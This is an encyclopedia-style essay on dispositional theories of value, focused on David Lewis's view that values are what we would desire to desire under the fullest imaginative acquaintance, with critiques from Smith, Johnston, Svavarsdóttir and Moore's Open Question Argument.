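# Imaginative acquaintance as a condition in dispositional theories of value

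## Values as what people would value under ideal conditions

On a dispositional theory of value, to be a value is to be something that certain people would be disposed to value under specified conditions. If friendship is a value, that is because people would value it in good conditions, though they may not value it now. The American philosopher David Lewis gave one of the best-known versions, in which the condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. This is roughly a vivid and thorough grasp, gained by imagining, of what it would be like for the thing to be realized.

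The idea comes from ordinary cases. An accountant in a large city badly wants to give up her job and keep a dairy farm. She has spent one weekend on a farm, in June, and has read a memoir by someone who made the same move. Her friends probably won't take the strength of her desire as much of a sign that the farm would be good for her, because she can picture so little of the life. She has no idea what it is like to milk cows at five on a February morning, or to have the company of the animals, which might turn out to be the best part. If she had worked on a farm for a year and still wanted to keep one, her friends would take her desire more seriously.

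People can want things that would not benefit them and fail to want things that would. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that the two of them are incompatible and the marriage would fail. He also describes someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste. Dispositional theorists still connect value with wanting despite such cases, but they appeal to the responses people would have in better conditions rather than their actual responses. This move is usually called idealization.

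### The schema and the colour comparison

In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value*, by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), Michael Smith describes a dispositional theory as one that analyses value in terms of a disposition to take a favourable attitude to certain actions or outcomes under suitable conditions. With letters for the parts that vary, the schema is:

*x* is a value if and only if subjects *S* would have response *R* to *x* in conditions *C*.

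This is only the outline of a theory until the letters are filled in. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, the reprint of his symposium paper, starts from a schema of this kind and draws five questions from it. What is the attitude of valuing? What sort of thing can be a value? Which conditions are ideal? Who are "we", the people whose dispositions count? And what is the modal status of the equivalence, that is, does the "if and only if" hold necessarily, and if so, with what kind of necessity? The answers to the first, third and fourth questions fill in *R*, *C* and *S* respectively.

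The model for this account of value is a standard account of colour. In a review of a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, Norlin (1995) gives the example that a thing counts as yellow if and only if it would look yellow to people of the right kind in the right conditions. Here *S* might be people with normal colour vision, *R* the experience of something's looking yellow, and *C* ordinary daylight. A lemon in a closed cupboard doesn't look any colour to anyone, but it is still yellow because it would look yellow to someone with normal colour vision in daylight. A white wall under a yellow lamp looks yellow but isn't yellow. The account gets both cases right because it appeals to a disposition and specifies which conditions matter.

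The choice of *S*, *R* and *C* matters for value too. If *S* is the accountant alone, the theory describes what is good for her. If *S* is everyone, or everyone in her society, it describes what is valuable for people generally, and she may be an exception. *R* might be wanting the farm, approving of it, or wanting to want it. A person can have one of these responses without another; many smokers, for example, want a cigarette but wish they did not. *C* might be a year's work on the farm, as her friends proposed, or a complete file of facts about dairy farming, a calm mood, or an hour of hard imagining.

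The survey *Response-Dependence Theories* (Pettit, 2005) points out that it must be possible to specify the conditions *C* independently, and not just as whatever conditions would guarantee the right response. Without that restriction, the schema is too easy to satisfy. For example, a thing is square if and only if it would look square to people who judge shapes correctly, in conditions that suit judging shapes correctly. This is true, but it explains nothing about squareness. Saying that a value is what people would value if they valued the right things fails to explain value in the same way.

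The schema also has a theoretical attraction, which Smith explains with a puzzle. Moral judgements seem to express beliefs, but they also seem to be necessarily connected to motivation. Someone who judges that she ought to help is, other things being equal, motivated to help. If motivation requires desire, and no belief is necessarily connected to any desire, these claims appear inconsistent. A dispositional theory offers a way to keep them all. It holds that the judgement expresses a belief about what people would be disposed to desire, so desire is part of the belief's content.

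### Making and tracking

An "if and only if" claim leaves open which side explains the other. Suppose an opinion pollster were so good that a candidate wins an election if and only if the pollster says so. The candidate would still win because of the votes, and the pollster would only be tracking the result.

On the dispositional theories at issue here, *x* is valuable because people in conditions *C* would respond to it in the relevant way. Someone could accept every instance of the schema and still reject this explanation, holding that these people are excellent detectors who respond to *x* because it is already valuable. Sobel, writing about a person's good, says that on a subjective account the relevant desire "grounds, not merely tracks" the truth about what is good for her. Kawall, in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), makes the same distinction for theories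 that define right action by the approval of an ideal observer, an imaginary judge with superb information. On these theories, acts are right because the observer would approve of them, and the observer is not just a good investigator who can identify acts that were already right.

Pettit contrasts two theories of why a thing is red if and only if it would look red in suitable conditions. On the first, redness just is the disposition to look red. On the second, "red" names a physical property, perhaps a way of reflecting light, and how things look explains only how the word came to name that property rather than another. Both theories accept the same biconditional, but the second makes it easier to say that a tomato looks red because it is red, since on the first, looking red is just the manifestation of that disposition.

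### The conditions from Mill to Railton

Philosophers were specifying *C* long before anyone wrote the schema with letters. For John Stuart Mill, the condition was experience. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as in amount. If all or almost all of those who have experienced two pleasures decidedly prefer one of them, apart from any feeling of moral obligation, then that one is the more desirable. Where these judges disagree, the majority decides. They must be "competently acquainted with both" pleasures. This requirement excludes the pig and the fool, who may think their own lives better than that of Socrates but "only know their own side of the question."

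Unlike Mill's judges, most people facing a choice have yet to live either of the lives on offer. Henry Sidgwick's version suits them better because it requires a forecast instead of experience. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick starts from Hobbes's view that a man's good is whatever he desires. But a man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him. In Sidgwick's terms, the bad effects are "fore-seen" but not "fore-felt". The man has the right belief about tomorrow, but his idea of it does too little to weaken his desire tonight. People can also be disappointed when they get what they want. Sidgwick therefore replaced the desired with the desirable, which is what a person would desire if he thought he could get it and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual," of having it.

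Sidgwick amends his account further to cover a person's good on the whole. He first suggests that it is what the person would seek if he could foresee all the consequences of seeking it and realize them adequately in imagination. But some ways of living change what people want. A man might sink into the life of "a contented pig" and never regret it, though he could have been something better. Sidgwick therefore has the man foresee and imagine the consequences of every line of conduct open to him, and do so now, before any of them has changed him. He thought this account was intelligible and involved no basic judgement of value. But he did not quite adopt it, because he found it closer to common sense to speak of what a person would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason.

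Sidgwick's chooser considers his own future life, whereas Roderick Firth, in a 1952 article, appealed to the reactions of a spectator. According to Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Firth took a statement that something has an ethical property to mean that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Firth's observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts and omnipercipient, which means roughly that he can picture all those facts as vividly as if he were perceiving them. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, he is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. The restriction to non-ethical facts avoids circularity, because an observer who already knew what was right could not be used to define it. Firth granted that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of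 God." The spectators David Hume and Adam Smith described in the eighteenth century were much more human. Smith's is a well-informed and impartial bystander, whom people learn to imagine by seeing how others judge them.

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) returned to the individual's own desires and described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. According to the definition quoted in Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the process confronts desires with relevant information by representing that information repeatedly, "in an ideally vivid way", and at an appropriate time. Brandt excluded anything that might bring in someone else's values, such as the prestige of a therapist, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, or artificially induced relaxation. A desire is rational if it would survive the process or be produced by it, and irrational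 if it would not survive. Brandt then proposed that talk of what a person rationally desires could replace talk of what is good.

Suppose the accountant went through this with her desire for the farm. She would repeatedly go over the working day, the debts and the winters, at moments when they could affect her, until the desire either faded or persisted. Brandt would count the desire as rational if it persisted. He accepted that this also makes a desire rational if it was learned so early and so firmly that no information could shift it.

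Peter Railton's "Facts and Values" (1986) changed the question for the informed person from what he wants for himself to what his actual self should want. What someone would want for himself once he knew everything can be a poor guide to what is good for him as he is. A man who knew every street of a city would not need a map, but he would want his actual self, who is lost there, to have one. For Railton, a person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances and made no mistakes in reasoning. Rosati calls this informed self the Ideal Advisor.

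Sobel places Railton in a tradition that starts with Mill and includes Sidgwick, Brandt, John Rawls, John Harsanyi and R. M. Hare. Their theories are usually called full-information accounts. They hold that a person's good is what she would want, or want herself to want, if fully informed about her options. As Norlin states the view, to be fully informed she must comprehend her situation and the ways her life might go "both intellectually and imaginatively". Philosophers dispute whether one mind could do that for very different lives.

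### Acquaintance, description and imagination

Two distinctions help explain what the imaginative part adds. The first, in Bertrand Russell's terms, is between knowing a thing by description and knowing it by acquaintance. Someone who has never eaten pineapple can learn that it is sweet and acidic, that it grows on a low plant, and that most people like it. He then knows truths about pineapple, which is knowledge by description. He does not yet know its taste, but one mouthful would acquaint him with it.

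Atiq (2021), in *Acquaintance, knowledge, and value*, defines acquaintance strictly as direct awareness of a quality, such as an apple's red or the ache in someone's head, with no fact, event or process in between. Nobody is acquainted with a proton in this sense, because people know protons by their effects and their role in explaining other things. Philosophers of value use the word more loosely, since a career or a marriage is not a single quality that anyone could perceive all at once. In this looser sense, being acquainted with a way of life means knowing what it is like to live it, as Mill's judges know both of the options they compare.

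The other distinction is between supposing and experiential imagining. The accountant can suppose that she owns the farm and work out the size of the loan, the price she needs for milk, and the number of days off she would have in a year. She can do this well while thinking only of figures. In experiential imagining, she recreates how things would look and feel. She is in the yard before dawn with cold hands, she has done this every day for a month, and the animals know her step. We can suppose things that we cannot experientially imagine. A mathematician can suppose that there is a largest prime number in order to prove that there is none, although there is nothing it would be like for there to be one. But supposing can leave desires unchanged, as it does for Sidgwick's champagne drinker, who correctly judges that the morning will be unpleasant but still wants another glass and pours it.

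Imaginative acquaintance is meant to combine the advantages of description and experience. Like a description, it is available to an accountant who has never lived on a farm. But it is also meant to give her the grasp of what that life is like that she would have gained from a year there.

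## Lewis's theory and the role of imaginative acquaintance

On David Lewis's theory, the accountant's friends would be right to discount her desire for a farm on the grounds that she can picture too little of the life. Imaginative acquaintance is the only condition Lewis puts under *C* in the schema. With the other letters filled in, his theory is that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to desire to desire it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it.

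Lewis described the theory as naturalistic, subjective and internalist. It is naturalistic because it defines value without evaluative terms and requires only things we need to believe in anyway, namely people, their desires, and facts about what they would desire if they imagined things better. It is subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, but people can still be mistaken about what is valuable. If the accountant says that farm life is a value, she is making a claim about how people would respond to something she has barely begun to imagine, and she may well be wrong. The theory is internalist because it connects value conceptually with motivation. Lewis later called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles", a phrase that Nolan (2021) takes up in *What Would Lewis Do?*. Most of the bells and whistles are in the condition of imaginative acquaintance.

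### Valuing as desiring to desire

Valuing is a state of mind directed at the thing valued, and Lewis looks for the right state among feelings, beliefs and desires. Feelings vary too much for valuing to be a feeling. Someone who values honesty may feel pride after a hard conversation, irritation with an evasive colleague and, most of the time, nothing in particular. If valuing friendship is instead believing that friendship is a value, then a value is whatever people in good conditions would believe to be a value, which tells us little about what a value is. Belief also would not explain why valuing is a favourable attitude, since a person can believe that a thing has some property and still be indifferent to the thing or hate it.

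That leaves desire, but valuing can't be simple desire, because people can desire what they do not value. Lewis's example is a thoughtful drug addict who desires the daze that the drug gives him and hates himself for desiring it. Even if the drug were free and safe, he would still want to be rid of the craving. He would like to want an ordinary, sober state of mind, which at present does not attract him at all.

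So the addict desires the high and has no desire for sobriety, but he desires to desire sobriety and not to desire the high. Lewis concludes that the addict values sobriety, and that valuing a thing is desiring to desire it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* traces this account of valuing to a 1971 paper by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. People who want exactly what they would like to want desire and value the same things, but for most people the two sometimes differ.

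Lewis's formula correctly places valuing at the second level of desire, not the third. A man might find opera dull and have no wish to enjoy it, but wish he had that wish because his friends have it. He wants to want to want opera. It would be odd to say that he already values it, though he would like to.

The formula needs one restriction, as a case in Frankfurt's paper shows. A doctor who treats addicts thinks he could help them better if he knew what their craving was like, so he wants to desire the drug. He doesn't want to take it, and he doesn't value it. The obvious repair is to count a desire to desire something as valuing it only when the person wants the desire because of what the thing is like, not because the desire would be useful. This fits well with an acquaintance condition, since what the person imagines is what the thing is like.

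Desiring to desire also links value to motivation. People who desire what they desire to desire will have a motive to promote what they believe to be good, and Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, takes explaining this to be the point of the analysis. Nolan points out that the link is indirect. On Lewis's theory, someone who believes that sobriety is a value believes that people would want to want it if they were fully acquainted with it. For that belief to motivate her, she must want to want sobriety now, with whatever acquaintance she has, and she must also actually want it. The addict wants to want sobriety but does not want it. A man who accepts on a friend's word that opera is a value, but cannot imagine what anyone gets out of it, may not even want to want it.

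Michael Smith had reservations about this kind of internalism. In his contribution to the symposium, he argues that anyone who judges an act desirable is either motivated to do it or irrational. The man who takes his friend's word about opera isn't motivated, but it seems harsh to call him irrational when he has just never managed to imagine it well. Lewis's looser link fits his case better, but it may be too loose to solve Smith's puzzle about how moral beliefs can be necessarily connected to motivation.

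### What can be a value

If valuing is desiring to desire, then whatever people can desire can be a value. Lewis thought that every desire is at bottom a desire to have some property oneself, which philosophers call a desire *de se*. Such desires need not be self-centred, because the properties include living in a world of a certain kind. Someone who wants an end to famine wants to live in a world without famine.

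Nolan uses two letters that Lewis wrote to the philosopher Philip Pettit in 1991 to show what follows for values. A person can pursue courage, which is trying to be courageous, or promote it, which is trying to make courage widespread. Two people who pursue courage have different goals, since each is trying to be courageous themselves, whereas two people who want the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain in the world have the same goal. Both kinds of goal can be values on Lewis's theory. The accountant's desire to farm is like the pursuit of courage, because she wants to live that life herself and someone else becoming a dairy farmer would not satisfy her desire.

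The theory covers value in general but gives no account of right action. Smith thinks a theory of rightness would have to combine a theory of value with other things. Nolan shows that the gap is awkward for Lewis, who held that "consequentialism is all wrong as everyday ethics". Consequentialism is the view that what matters morally is, at bottom, how good the outcomes are. If a woman wants everything she would want to want on full acquaintance, and nothing else, she will pursue what is valuable. It isn't clear why she would keep a promise that got in the way, unless keeping her own promises is among the things she values. Nolan tentatively concludes that Lewis thought of duties and loyalties in this way, as values that each person pursues in her own case.

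### The fullest possible acquaintance

Lewis introduces his condition with examples of people who value things they cannot picture. One might value the life of a free spirit who owes nothing to law, custom or anyone he loves. Another might value a world of perfect harmony, where people always agree. If they have little idea what these things would be like, their valuing them has little bearing on whether the things are values. In a world without disagreement, for instance, nobody would ever talk you out of a mistake. Someone who imagined a month there in detail might or might not still want to want it, but his attitude would then be some evidence of whether such a world is a value.

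Lewis holds that if someone vividly and thoroughly imagined how things would be with a supposed value realized, his valuing it would be a better indicator that it is a value. If he had the fullest imaginative acquaintance humanly possible, his valuing it would be an infallible indicator. Lewis then includes that condition in his definition of value. The philosopher David Enoch has objected that a "better indicator" sounds like an indicator of something already there. On Lewis's view, though, the infallibility comes from the definition and not from the powers of the imagination, much as the metal bar that once defined the metre could not have been the wrong length.

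Unlike Firth's ideal observer, Lewis's subject is one of us who has imagined one thing as well as is humanly possible. This limit keeps the definition tied to human dispositions, since there may be no saying what we would want if we had minds utterly unlike our own. But the fullest acquaintance human beings could have with a life of ten thousand years may be rather poor, and oddly, our response under that acquaintance would still settle whether such a life is a value. Lewis had also argued, in a sentence Kind quotes, that having an experience is "the best way or perhaps the only way" to learn what it is like.

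Lewis's condition is shorter than Brandt's or Railton's. He does not separately require full information, sound reasoning, calm or impartiality. His condition still brings in some information, because imagining a thing thoroughly means imagining it as it would be. If the accountant leaves the debts out of her picture of the farm, she is acquainting herself with a different farm. Other facts are harder to imagine. She can know that one farm in twenty fails within some period, and she can imagine failing, but it is not obvious what she would imagine differently if the figure were one in ten. This may matter less than it seems, because such odds bear on whether she should take the risk, while Lewis's definition is about whether the life is a value.

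#### Alternatives

Lewis requires much less knowledge of the alternatives than Mill or Sidgwick did. He wants the person to imagine how it would be if the supposed value were realized, and "perhaps" also how it would be if it were not. Even with that addition, the accountant would need to imagine only the farm and life without it, not the lives of a novelist and a nun.

Lewis can ask for less because his question is different. Sidgwick wanted to know what is best for someone on the whole, which requires comparison. Lewis's definition considers separately whether each thing is a value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this allows different goods to have different conditions of full acquaintance, and Lewis suggests that it may be impossible to imagine several of them properly at once. While a man is imagining the free spirit's life, he may be unable to fully imagine being bound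 to a family for forty years. On another day, the reverse may be true. If he would value each when fully acquainted with it, both are values, although he would never appreciate both at the same time.

This suits Lewis's pluralism. Nolan quotes Lewis's conviction that values are diverse and incommensurable, and conflict in such a way that even God could not pursue some without betraying others. A theory on which one perfectly informed judge ranks everything would fit poorly with that conviction. But Lewis gives no account of how to balance conflicting values, so his theory offers limited help to someone who has to choose between them. The accountant could establish that farm life and her city life are both values and still not know whether to quit her job.

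#### Acquaintance that changes the person

Imagining something at length can change the person who imagines it. A novelist who spends two years imagining a torturer's thoughts might become more horrified by cruelty, or less. If he has grown used to cruelty, and has even begun to want to want what the torturer wants, we may be inclined to say that the exercise damaged him and taught him nothing about value.

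Lewis's definition has no clause that excludes such cases, but the word "disposed" may help. Unfired clay is not brittle, and firing it would give it a new disposition rather than bring out one it already had. Similarly, a defender of Lewis could say that the definition concerns dispositions we already have, which imagining only triggers, and that the novelist's imagining gave him a new one. But Lewis's wording is that we "would be disposed, under ideal conditions," to value the thing. Read literally, this includes dispositions we would acquire only under those conditions, as clay acquires brittleness in a kiln. The distinction is also hard to apply to people. When the accountant comes to love early mornings after imagining a hundred of them, there may be no fact about whether she discovered a taste she already had or acquired a new one.

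### A method for finding values

Under this definition, you find out whether something is a value by imagining it as vividly and thoroughly as you can and seeing whether you value it. Nobody will reach the fullest possible acquaintance, but Lewis only asks that you come so close that further imagining would not change your response. You can't be certain that you have come that close, so your valuing is fallible evidence, which improves as your acquaintance does. For the accountant, this means imagining the February mornings as well as the June ones, talking to people who gave up farming as well as people who stayed, and noticing whether her attitude has stopped changing.

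Many philosophers who reject the theory would accept the method. In *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, a lecture on what an account of the concept of value must explain, Svavarsdóttir (2020) calls a very similar method the canonical one for identifying basic value. We get clear about what an object is like and see whether our emotions and motives respond in a way that gives us at least a vicarious experience of valuing it for its own sake. Lewis treats the method as evidence for his theory. He claims that when people investigate values, they ignore the possibility that values might differ from what we are disposed to value. It would be strange to ignore a real possibility so consistently, but the dispositional theory implies that this one isn't real.

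But people also use judgements of value to criticize their own attitudes, and Svavarsdóttir raises what she calls the "So What?" objection about this use. Suppose a man has given twenty years to local politics and begins to wonder whether it was worth it. It may seem beside the point to tell him that he is the sort of person who would value it on full acquaintance, since he already knows that he values it and is asking whether he should.

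Svavarsdóttir's suggestion depends on what the man wants from the inquiry. He may want only the correct answer, in which case he should be delighted to get it from an oracle, or he may want to go through the thinking and feeling for himself, in which case the oracle would spoil the exercise. She thinks that dispositional theorists should understand the inquiry as the exercise. Lewis need not agree, since on his theory there is a fact about the man's dispositions that the oracle could report. But the suggestion fits Lewis's account of valuing. The oracle could give the man a true belief that local politics is a value, but that belief would not by itself make him want to want it, whereas going through the exercise might.

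### Who "we" are

So far "we" has stood for whoever is doing the imagining. If it means all human beings, then friendship isn't a value if even one person would be indifferent to it on full acquaintance. If it means only the speaker, then when the accountant praises farm life and her brother criticizes it, each is describing their own dispositions, and they aren't disagreeing.

Lewis declined to fix in advance whose dispositions count. On his view, someone who says that friendship is a value makes several claims at once, some much stronger than others. The strongest is that all of humanity is disposed to value it. The weaker ones cover only everyone nowadays, everyone except a few unusual people far away, the two people talking, or just the speaker herself. She claims as much as she can get away with, retreating to weaker claims if the stronger ones turn out to be false, and she needn't decide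 how far she would retreat until someone challenges her. Value is then conditionally relative, meaning that it is relative if people's dispositions differ and absolute otherwise. In the limiting case, as Nolan notes, a person who talks about value speaks only for herself.

This seems a fair description of many arguments about value. People begin by talking as if everyone were alike, try to get the other person to see what they see, and say "well, it matters to me" only when that fails. Allowing this retreat also makes the theory usefully modest, because Lewis does not have to predict that human beings would converge. The weakness is that once the accountant and her brother are each making a claim only about themselves, both can be right, and it becomes hard to say what they were arguing about.

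The philosopher Andy Egan has tried to remove this weakness using ideas from Lewis's own philosophy. In his view, a dispositional theory faces a dilemma when people's dispositions differ. Either nothing is a value, because nothing would draw the response from everybody, or value divides into value-for-me and value-for-you, and people talk past each other. Egan proposes that the content of a value judgement is a property that the judge ascribes to herself, just as Lewis took the object of a desire to be a property the person wants to have. To judge that farm life is a value is to take oneself to be disposed to value it. The accountant accepts this content and her brother rejects it, so they have a subject in common. It is less clear that they disagree, because she can also accept "I am hungry" and he can reject it without any dispute between them. But when they argue about farming, they also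 suppose themselves to be alike, and each tries to show the other how someone like them would respond.

Railton, whose own theory concerns an individual's good, finds much of Lewis's account congenial. He discusses it using the word "relationalism", on which value depends on whom something is valuable for, rather than on who is speaking. Hay is nutritious for cows and not for people, and this is true whoever says it. Similarly, solitude could be valuable for some people and not for others without the truth varying from speaker to speaker. A conditional relationalism of this kind fits Lewis's pluralism and his sense of how much people vary.

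### An analysis that is not obvious

Lewis's remaining question is what status the "if and only if" has. He answers that it is analytic, meaning true in virtue of what the word "value" means. This is the most ambitious part of the theory, and there is a famous argument against it.

Before Lewis read the paper to the Aristotelian Society in 1989, he joked, "I am the person Moore warned you against," according to a witness whom Pigden cites. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore had attacked the suggestion that "good" means what we desire to desire, which he chose as one of the more plausible definitions of its kind. Pigden argues that Moore's likely source was Bertrand Russell, who had proposed the definition in an 1897 paper to the Apostles, a secret Cambridge society to which Moore also belonged. Moore kept the society's secrets so carefully that for most of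 the following century almost nobody knew whom he was attacking.

Moore's objection is the Open Question Argument. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", then anyone who understood the words would see at once that the answer to "Is what we desire to desire good?" is yes. But people can understand the question and still doubt the answer. So the definition is wrong, and Moore thought the same argument would refute any definition of "good" in non-evaluative terms.

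The argument depends on the assumption that if two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see on reflection that they do. Pigden explains why hardly anyone now accepts this. If it were true, no analysis of a concept could be both correct and informative, because competent speakers would learn nothing new from a correct one. Lewis gives the example of an instantaneous rate of change, an idea people used long before anyone produced the modern definition, in which the average rate over a short interval can be brought as close as you like to a limit by making the interval short enough. Many people who understood talk of speed at an instant would have found that definition surprising and could have seriously doubted it, yet it is a good analysis of what they meant.

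Lewis adds that his own definition may be analytic on one way of making "value" precise and not on another. Similarly, one reasonable way of using "mountain" rules out mountains under five hundred metres by definition, while another makes their existence an empirical question. Lewis did not claim to have found the single everyday sense of "value", and he doubted that it has only one. This protects him from Moore's objection, but the less he claims for the definition as a report of what people mean, the more its acceptance depends on how well it works as an account of value.

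### Values outside our dispositions

If the definition is analytic, then necessarily something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it on full acquaintance. Many people will feel that they can conceive of exceptions. Lewis admits that counterexamples are "not obviously impossible", but he asks for a story about some specific thing that explains how it could be a value although we are not disposed to value it, or the other way round. He finds the insistence that such cases are possible "bald and unconvincing" without "corroborative detail".

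It is harder than it sounds to find a disvalue that we are disposed to value. Many people love dominating others, but domination is not an example because, as Pigden observes on Lewis's behalf, these people need not want to want it, and would not if they were free of the defects that make them less than ideal. The two-level account of valuing rules out many easy counterexamples in this way.

One of Svavarsdóttir's two challenges describes a person who cares about having her surroundings extremely clean and neat, yet doubts that this is of great value. Svavarsdóttir aims the case at Lewis's evidence, not directly at his definition. Lewis claimed that people who investigate values ignore the possibility that values differ from what we are disposed to value, but this person seems to take it seriously. Lewis could reply that she may desire cleanliness without desiring to desire it, in which case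 she doesn't value it in his sense. Or she may value it and doubt only that its value is great, which his definition doesn't address. But some people have no wish to be less tidy, know precisely what a spotless kitchen is like, and still wonder whether it has any value. Lewis could say that they are wondering whether others would share their attitude, or whether it would last. That may be so, but it reinterprets what they take themselves to be wondering, and it weakens the claim that everyone ignores the possibility.

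Her other challenge takes its supporting detail from theology. Pigden suggests how such a story might go when he imagines that Martin Luther would have thought it ridiculous to take the desires of fallen human beings, even their desires about their desires, as a guide to the good. Suppose that God made people for humble obedience, and that the Fall damaged them so thoroughly that they would prefer to run their own affairs even after imagining an obedient life as clearly as possible. Obedience would then be a value that we are not disposed to value. Many people have believed something close to this, and they don't seem to have been misusing the word "value".

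Pigden's own example comes from science fiction. Aliens see human beings as a greedy, stupid species that wrecks every planet it reaches. A detailed enough story can make a reader sympathize for a moment with the extermination of the human race. Pigden concludes that human extinction is conceivably good from the point of view of the universe, although people would not want to want it under ideal conditions. He doesn't think it is good, but his argument requires only that it could be. He regards this as evidence against the definition, but not as proof.

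The theological story is the harder of these cases for Lewis. Pigden's aliens persuade, so far as they do, by getting the reader to feel the attraction of a universe without us, which is a form of imaginative acquaintance. If the attraction lasted under the fullest acquaintance, we would be disposed to value extinction, and if it faded, Lewis could say that we had lost the reason for thinking extinction a value. Luther's believer, however, accepts on authority that obedience is good and expects to feel no attraction to it. Lewis could answer that the believer has described only what God values, but the believer would deny this, and nothing in his use of "good" shows that he is confused.

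Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not successfully defended his theory as an analysis of our ordinary concept of value, but she leaves open that it could be a proposal to reform the concept. Lewis claimed little about the everyday sense of the word, so her conclusion damages his position less than it might seem to.

### Values strictly and loosely speaking

Lewis was more troubled by the thought that what is valuable depends on what we happen to be like. We might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, to use his examples, and they would then seem to have been values. He could avoid this conclusion by adding "actually" to the definition, so that values are what we are disposed to value as we actually are. Seasickness would then not be a value even in a world where everyone would want to want it. But people in that world could use the word "value" by the same rule as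 we do, and they would be speaking truly when they called seasickness a value. Lewis admitted that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to making value depend on our dispositions.

Some people think that a genuine value would have to attract anyone who understood it, whatever that person's psychology. J. L. Mackie thought that ordinary value judgements imply something like this, that nothing in the world meets that requirement, and that the judgements are therefore false. Lewis grants that Mackie is right strictly speaking, but holds that, loosely speaking, there are plenty of values, because the things we are disposed to value come close enough to deserve the name, if imperfectly.

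Lewis compares value with simultaneity. Physicists discovered that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on a frame of reference, contrary to what most people had supposed. One could conclude that nothing is ever simultaneous with anything else, or that simultaneity is a little different from what we thought. Lewis considered the choice between such responses about value largely a matter of temperament, and he preferred the second, calmer one.

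## Whether the condition makes things valuable or only reveals value

Suppose the accountant and her brother each work on a dairy farm for a year and come to know the life about equally well. She still wants to want it, and he does not. A realist about value, who thinks that some things are valuable whatever our attitudes to them, may suspect that one of them has missed something about farm life. On Lewis's view, perhaps neither has. If further acquaintance would not change their responses, the life is a value for her and not for him.

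Lewis and the realist agree that the year on the farm was worth having, but the realist can explain why more easily. If value is there to be found, people who know a thing well are better placed to find it. It is less obvious why they should need to know the thing well first if their valuing it is what makes it valuable.

### Reason instead of acquaintance

The other two contributors to the 1989 symposium, Michael Smith and Mark Johnston, also tied value to our responses, but they described the conditions in terms of reason. Smith's symposium paper gives a theory of right action, on which an act is right if the agent would want to do it after deliberating according to certain principles of reason. One such principle might be that it is to some extent desirable to relieve someone's pain if you can. If this principle is valid, a man who knows he could relieve a stranger's pain but has no desire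 to is irrational, much as he would be if he wanted to catch a train but had no desire to go to the station.

Smith argues for bringing in reason by using an example from Philippa Foot. The people of Leningrad defended their city through the siege because they loved it, and it didn't trouble them that reason did not require this love. Foot thought that people could care about justice in the same way. Smith objects that a citizen of Leningrad can admit that he would have loved Berlin if he had grown up there, so it would be absurd for him to disapprove of Berliners for loving Berlin. If our concern for justice were like that, it would be just as absurd to disapprove of someone who cares only for himself. Smith thinks that disapproving of this man means supposing that he has made a mistake. Acquaintance alone can't guarantee that he has, because he could imagine a just society in full detail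 and remain indifferent to it.

Smith said that his theory of rightness did not compete with Lewis's theory of value, but he and Lewis disagree about how much reason can contribute. Lewis thought that counting the disposition to value genuine values as part of rationality would only "juggle terms," and Smith cites the remark to reject it.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith applied his approach to everything desirable in itself. Smith explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) that something counted as desirable only if every possible being whose desires were immune to rational criticism would want it. Agreement among actual people was not enough, because even if everyone alive wanted only pleasure, that would be an arbitrary fact about them, and people elsewhere might have wanted something different. Lewis accepted this sort of contingency, though not entirely happily.

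Smith now thinks his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who are thinly disguised versions of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each thinks carefully about the other's premises and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon ends up thinking that morality consists of principles people could justify to one another. Smith can't say that the ideal reasoner is the one who starts from the truth about what is desirable, since he is trying to explain what is desirable by what ideal reasoners would want. He had once tried to disqualify dissenters for groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but found he could not say what these were without assuming which desires were the right ones.

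Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing have their own standard of goodness. We can call a parasite that lives well off its host a good parasite without approving of parasites. Agents act on their desires and on their beliefs about how to satisfy them, and Smith holds that the best agents would robustly do what they have most reason to do, meaning they would still do it if circumstances were somewhat different. This is difficult for an agent if his later self may want to wreck his plans or his neighbours may get in his way. Smith concludes that ideal agents would want everyone to be able to learn how to satisfy their desires and to satisfy them, and would want not to interfere when people do so.

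If this argument works, Smith gets some convergence without first settling who is right in ethics. But a tyrant with a secure hold on power may not care how reliably he would get his way in worlds where he was weaker, and it isn't clear that he is making a mistake. The argument also has little bearing on dairy farming. Beyond helping and not interfering, what is desirable still depends, for Smith, on what the particular agent would want once his desires were in order, so on such matters his view remains fairly close to Lewis's.

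Johnston argued that imaginative acquaintance is not enough and that a value is something practical reason favours valuing. A kind of case that Smith takes from Michael Stocker helps explain the appeal of such a view. People who are in despair, or just exhausted, can see all the good there is to be gained and have no desire to pursue it. A man in this state might imagine an evening with his oldest friends in complete detail and feel nothing. His imagination is working, so Lewis's condition gives us no reason to discount his response, but it would be odd to treat that response as evidence against the value of friendship. Lewis can partly answer this, since many people in despair badly want to want things, and this counts as valuing them in his sense. But despair can also remove the desire to desire.

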